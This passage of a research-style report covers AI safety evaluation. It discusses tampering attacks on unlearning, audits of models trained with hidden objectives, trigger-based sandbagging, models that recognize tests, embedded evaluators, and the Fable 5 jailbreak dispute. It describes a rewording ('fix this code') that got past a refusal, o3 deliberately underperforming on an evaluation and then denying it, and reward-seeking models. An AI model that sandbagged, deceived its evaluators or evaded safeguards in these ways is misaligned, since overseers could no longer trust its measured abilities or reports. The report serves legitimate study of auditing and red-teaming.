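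The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back. Five of their attacks searched for prompts, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights. The table shows models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would get about 25%. It uses the best version from each unlearning method.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
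|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that Representation Rerouting had removed the knowledge almost completely, but tampering brought the score back to nearly that of the original model. No fine-tuning attack used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points. TAR resisted best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

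The experiment compares changing the prompt with changing the model, which is not quite the same as comparing outsiders with insiders, because two of the five prompt attacks used gradients. An outsider could not have run those two on a closed model.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. It therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of how well an unfamiliar attack would work, but testers relying on it would have underestimated the institute's attack on the other five models.

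Some gentler forms of tampering, such as deleting some weights or fine-tuning the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, better predicted which models would be easy to attack with prompts. Adding results from tampering, which requires inside access, to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack modestly raised the correlation between forecast and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

All these results come from versions of one small model. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine versions that differed in how other developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, or not to. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether the success of tampering predicts the success of prompts. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defenses in one toolkit so that researchers can run such comparisons on more models. It also measures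 whether a model stays capable after tampering, because a model that has lost its abilities along with its refusals is of little use to an attacker.

### Looking for planted behaviors

Tampering shows what a model can do, but auditors also want to know how it tends to behave, including any habits it conceals. To learn which kinds of access help, researchers plant a behavior in a model and challenge auditors to find it.

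In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential exercise of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then gave human teams different kinds of access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, and a team that already knows the answer can't repeat the exercise.

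Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or slipping messages about AI welfare into text that appears likely to become training data. They trained some models on conversations that showed the behavior and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

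| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Starting the reply, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

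In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user. The agent could also have the model write the user's next message, or it could write the first words of the model's reply and let the model finish. These techniques may reveal things the model has learned to hide only when it answers as an assistant. Without the helper, another language model that wrote a large variety of prompts, the three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

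White-box tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behavior from documents and had weaker training against confession. On these models, five white-box tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone. Adjusting activations towards honesty did harm because it led models to report faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time.

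The internals did contain useful evidence. One of the easier models was skeptical about AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs with chat. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into features that people can interpret, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. Two of the black-box techniques with a helper reached 15.

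In another case, the sparse autoencoder pointed to programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent didn't work out what this meant. The scores therefore depend on the agent as well as the access. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, so a more capable auditor might get more out of the white-box tools.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had found much the same with different secrets. One of their models gave answers that assumed the user was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques for eliciting secrets were starting the model's reply for it and having it write the user's messages. White-box methods also helped, but less, even though a model has to represent a secret internally to act on it.

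Both studies call these techniques black-box because the auditor only sends and reads text. But customers of an ordinary chat product can't write the model's side of the conversation or remove the chat format, and Cywiński and colleagues describe some of this access as non-standard. Such customers have access closest to that of the agent that had only chat, which succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Control over the exact text the model receives helped most in these experiments, and a developer could give outside testers that control without showing them weights or activations.

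### Behavior that depends on a rare trigger

Automated attackers rely on some failed attempts coming closer to success than others. A backdoor may give them no such signal, because the model behaves normally until the exact trigger appears. The search is then like guessing a PIN, where a wrong guess doesn't reveal whether any of the digits were right. If the trigger is five particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random guess has a one in 10²⁵ chance of being right.

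*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest about triggers of this kind, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and a blue team examined them. Sandbagging is when a model conceals its true abilities, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Two of the models sandbagged unless the input contained a trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

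One sandbagging model, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many kinds of task unless the input began with a string of reserved tokens. The other, Oak, sandbagged only on cybersecurity tasks, and its trigger was the indentation of the text describing the available tools. Oak did badly if each line was indented by the usual four spaces and well if it was indented by two, a change that anyone could have made but no one had a reason to try.

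The blue team had the models' weights and could change any part of the input, but for the first 160 person-hours it was not allowed to train them. It mostly read transcripts and tried prompts. It classified only one of the five models correctly, suspected all three honest ones, and said it was confident that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. The team also had probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. These would have somewhat improved its predictions, but they also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

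In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The team classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance. But training did expose Cedar, which performed at full strength on a type of test question after learning from a single correct answer. The team ran out of time before it could try this on Oak's cybersecurity tasks, but a later analysis showed it would have worked there too.

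The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This makes it harder to catch a deceptive model, but it matters much less when testers want to know how dangerous a model could be, since they need the score after training. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely do such training before measuring dangerous abilities.

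The red team had trained these models to sandbag, as a malicious developer might. A model that came to hide its abilities in some other way might be harder to unlock. The exercise also had only one blue team, so it can't show how often auditors in general would fail.

AuditBench includes a more natural trigger that black-box techniques did find. One of its models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, because it had learned from material about such users. From these, the agent could work out what to test. With this technique and a helper, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The same technique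 did not expose the hidden triggers in the sandbagging exercise.

### Models that recognize a test

Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, which is like having a trigger that outside testers set off by accident. Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. If its real failure rate is *f*, then on average

measured failure rate = (1 − *r*) × *f*.

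Suppose also that a tester sees no failures in 1,000 tests. By the rule in the previous section, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%. But if the model recognized 99% of the tests, only about ten were informative, which raises the upper bound to about 26%. An outsider usually has no good way to measure *r*.

A model's ability to recognize tests is a smaller problem for tests of jailbreaks than for tests of conduct. An attacker can copy a successful test prompt word for word, so the model can't distinguish the test from the attack. But to test whether an agent would deceive an honest employee, testers have to invent an employee, a company and some files, and the model may notice that the details are too neat. Tests of dangerous abilities can fail for the same reason. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation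 and then denied it.

Several findings from 2026 suggest that current models have this problem. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. The two organizations also found that during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what the user asked for.

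Another Apollo paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that visible misbehavior is becoming rarer in the leading models. This could mean that the models are better aligned, or just better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. The researchers found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their products increases this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model would probably behave better in tests than in use.

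Evaluators have raised the same worry about particular safety reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessments of whether several Claude Opus models might sabotage the company's work. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, a summary written by a language model, lists evaluation awareness among METR's concerns. METR still generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low.

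Evaluators with inside access can read a model's unedited reasoning, which may include remarks that a situation looks like a test. They can also examine records of real rather than staged work inside the company, and compare versions of the model saved during training to see when a habit appeared. None of this is conclusive, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with the raw reasoning.

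### Who has inside access now

Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work at the developer's premises, just as nuclear inspectors work at the sites they inspect. Two AI developers have now adopted a version of this, although the evaluators are there by agreement with the company and don't have an inspector's powers.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The company wants outsiders to check its decisions, but says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. They have company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic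 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

METR staff had already been at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a fairly small study, which used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

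The results include information that no amount of prompting could have revealed. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version, which put the central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

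Readers can't check most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to rely on METR's judgment of it.

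OpenAI followed a month later. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
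- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

Depending on the task, these assessors may see unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and they can question the researchers responsible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the limits on this access for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines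 to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise. Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's part in particular looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. This is close to the conflict O'Neil warned about, since Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for the people who will fix the problems.

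By early December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that this may leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding on either of its questions. There is no agreed standard for what such evaluators should see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar partnership with the consulting company in September, acknowledged this, and said there were also no standards for how evaluators should report what they see and no settled way to pay for their work.

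## When does a successful attack overstate the danger?

Testers with more access usually find more failures, but many of those failures would never hurt anyone. A jailbroken model may give a wrong answer, or one that anyone could find with a search engine. It may also give a correct, hard-to-find answer to someone who can't use it. Attack success rates usually count all of these as successes.

For a successful attack to cause harm, the answer has to be correct and complete enough to act on. It has to give the attacker something they couldn't easily have got elsewhere. It also has to reach a person who is able and willing to use it before the developer closes the account. Let *q* be the share of successes that are correct, *u* the share of those that add something new, and *d* the share of those that reach such a person in time. Then the number of dangerous answers among *N* successes is

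*N* × *q* × *u* × *d*.

Hypothetical shares of 60%, 10% and 20% multiply to 1.2%, so only 12 of 1,000 successful attacks would produce dangerous answers. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, 12 would be far too many. The shares also depend on the attacker, because a skilled one who can recognize a bad answer will keep asking until they get a good one.

### Answers that don't work

An automated attack needs a judge to score replies as it runs, so it tends to find replies that the judge overrates. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The paper is a later version of AIS's study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with a newer model, Fable 5.1, and a stricter check. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every reply that the attack's own scorer had marked as a success, and Franco counted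 a reply only if at least four judges agreed.

The panel confirmed 93.8% of the replies the scorer flagged for one combination of attack and target, but only 15.5% when PAIR attacked Opus 4.8. PAIR's confirmed success rate against Opus 4.8 was 7.7% of attempts, while the scorer's verdicts alone would have put it at about 49%.

The five judges also disagreed. Four judges rated between 58% and 67% of the same 6,840 replies as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% that way. They judged whether a reply was harmful but did not test whether its instructions work. The forbidden requests ranged from malware to copyright infringement and medical advice, so some confirmed successes matter far more than others.

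In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tried to check the instructions themselves. Their program, SEAV, splits a reply into steps and searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant. It then works out which steps depend on others, checks that they are in a workable order, and scores the reply from 0 to 1 for how well someone could follow it. A score above 0.25 counts as a successful attack.

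The researchers ran SEAV on multi-step replies that four public collections had recorded as successful jailbreaks:

| Collection | Recorded successes | Successes according to SEAV | Share reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |

These samples are small, and Wu and colleagues point out that the last column measures disagreement with the original labels, not proven errors. SEAV also makes mistakes. In another test, on 154 replies in which models gave deliberately false answers instead of refusing, SEAV accepted 42% as successful jailbreaks, while five other judging methods accepted between 57% and 96%. SEAV can also accept instructions that are too vague to follow, such as to tighten something until it is secure.

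The order of the steps has little effect on many judges' verdicts. Wu and colleagues reordered the steps in 137 everyday how-to guides so that at least one step in each came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT, an existing grader, had accepted nearly all the original guides, and its verdict changed on only 1.5% of those after the reordering. SEAV's verdict changed on 61%.

A wrong answer can still reveal a weakness that the developer needs to fix. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model should refuse some requests, such as those for chemical weapons, even if its answer would be wrong. SEAV also assesses one reply at a time, so it could miss an attacker who collects a working procedure in pieces over several conversations.

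### Whether a jailbreak makes the model worse

A model that can answer a question correctly may give a worse answer when jailbroken, because the disguise that gets the request past its refusals can also make the question harder. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect without testing dangerous instructions. They trained or instructed models to refuse multiple-choice biology questions and mathematics problems, all with known answers, then jailbroke the models and graded their responses.

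They defined the jailbreak tax as

(accuracy before the refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before the refusals,

where the accuracy when jailbroken covers only the questions that the model answered. If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

Researchers tested eight jailbreaks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Filling the prompt with examples of a model complying reduced the models' accuracy only slightly. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, even though the researchers had told the attacker not to change the question. An attack could therefore have a nearly perfect success rate and still produce mostly useless answers.

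Jailbreaks impair newer models much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, which were Haiku 4.5, the more capable Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and the most capable, Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. Nineteen hid the request in a code or cipher, such as Morse code, and the other nine used techniques such as role-play and prompt injection. The models answered harmless questions from five biology tests.

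On average, a jailbreak lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, a relative loss of 33.1%. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.1 points, or 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost less partly because stronger models are better at reading ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Performance fell more on reasoning than on recall. Averaged over all the models, the relative drop was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and 12.0% on a test of hazardous biology that depends mainly on knowledge. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful fell by 40%. Attackers may therefore lose more of a model's ability when they want it to carry out a long task than when they want a fact.

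These results don't show that PAIR and TAP now work without a loss, because neither was among the 28 jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the one that scored best. They could do that because they had the answer key, which a novice who wants a weapon doesn't have. The study used only Claude models, but it was done by Anthropic's own researchers, who might have been expected to prefer the opposite result. They advise developers not to rely on a jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

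### What the attacker could get anyway

Even a correct answer may make no difference to an attacker. Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that starts with "capability gain", or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating, however clever it is. For other jailbreaks, the rating also depends on how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The ratings run from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

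Anthropic illustrates the severity scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic counts other companies' models among the tools an attacker already has. If every developer did the same, each could dismiss a jailbreak because its rivals' models gave the same help. The scale also gives the highest scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts. That makes sense if the worst attacks require expertise, but a model that gives thousands of novices ordinary skills could also do a lot of damage.

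### Safeguards left out of the test

Many tests leave out a product's filters or the risk of losing an account. This is reasonable for estimating what someone who stole the model's weights could do, but it overstates what a customer could do. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from FAR.AI, argues that companies should report safety tests both with and without safeguards.

Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks show how much difference a filter can make. The researchers applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests and checked whether Anthropic's classifier blocked the resulting exchange. They did this for the three models that Anthropic protects with such classifiers.

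| Type of jailbreak | Exchanges that got past the classifier | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Less than 5% |
| The best prompt injection | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Close to none | Varied |

A test of the models without the classifier could have counted many of the jailbreaks in the last row as successes. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that AISI reported in February 2026, searches for a string to put before a request so that the classifier lets the request through. The request stays the same, so the model can ignore the string and answer as usual.

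Counting only the requests that a model answers raises an attack's measured success rate. In Franco's results, TAP succeeded on about the same share of answered requests against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Over all attempts, the rates were 8.5% and 5.0%. They differ mostly because Fable 5 replied to only 56% of requests, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%.

The risk of a ban is harder to account for. A search such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking relies on seeing which requests the classifier blocks, so it has to send many that get blocked. Suppose it needs 500 blocked requests, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting the account banned. An ordinary customer with one account would have less than a 1% chance of finishing before being banned. A tester whose account was exempt from bans would always finish, and would report a success that few customers could repeat.

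On the same assumptions, a criminal with a supply of stolen keys would lose five accounts on average, and could apply what they learned on one account to the next. Bans would have to come much faster, or cover whole groups of accounts at once, to stop them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes monitoring as a main part of the company's defenses. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, but the statement doesn't give a figure for how often monitoring stops attackers before they get what they want.

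### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a dispute about one jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models off the market. The company had released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and told Anthropic.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another subject. At their suggestion, Jassy then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes.

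That evening, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's legal basis. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised for years that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned.

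#### "Fix this code"

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She describes the report in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code." They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

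Moussouris argues that Fable 5's behavior was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws in this way every day. A model that couldn't help them would be worse at repairing software, while attackers would still have foreign and open-weight models. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from The Atlantic's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* in which she calls the behavior "the model working as intended" and says Anthropic was not paying her.

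Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the technique a minor bypass. In the company's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tested, including Haiku 4.5, could do the same. By this account, Fable 5's answers were correct but gave an attacker almost nothing new.

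#### The case for concern

Administration officials described a much more serious problem. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That contradicts both Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts of the Amazon report, and the letter to Anthropic gave no details. Officials also said Anthropic had dismissed their first warnings, which a source close to the company denied.

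There are better arguments for the government's concern. Anthropic says the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Safeguards control the public's access to those abilities, and Amazon had got past one of them with a simple change of wording. Weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but those were known or planted, so that result doesn't show what the same wording would have produced on code with harder, undiscovered flaws.

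The exploit code is also hard to dismiss. Anthropic considers exploit development useful to defenders but high-risk, and lists it among the things Fable 5's classifiers should block. Yet the company described everything in Amazon's report as routine defensive work. An attacker also doesn't always need a universal jailbreak. A narrow one may be enough to break into a particular system, and if it stops working, the attacker can look for another.

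Mayer Brown calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented, but accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence using the models had "a factual basis in public record". But the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over its choice of organizations to receive Mythos, one of which they suspected of ties to China. The order is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was.

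#### The July redeployment

The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On June 26, it allowed a group of trusted American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, but the letter did not mention changing the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, which referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement.

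By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique from Amazon's report over 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, it said, the model might give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

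The 99% figure applies to one known technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to block, so it doesn't measure how the classifier would do against an attacker who kept changing the wording. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards block the request, an attacker could get much the same result from that model.

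The change causes more false alarms for defenders. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how many. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that she had warned about this, and that most organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5.

#### The jailbreaks on social media

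The Amazon finding is easy to confuse with a separate claim on X. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced they had "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with the model's supposed system prompt.

Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after refusing, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers. SecurityWeek cites no independent check of either side's account. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) nevertheless treated Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks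 as already bypassed.

Amazon's is the only one of these claims that both Anthropic and an outside expert have confirmed, and they confirmed only what the model did, not that it was dangerous. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Franco's automated attacks later produced 620 replies from Fable 5 that the panel of judges confirmed as harmful, but the attempts to get help with exploits or ransomware almost always failed.
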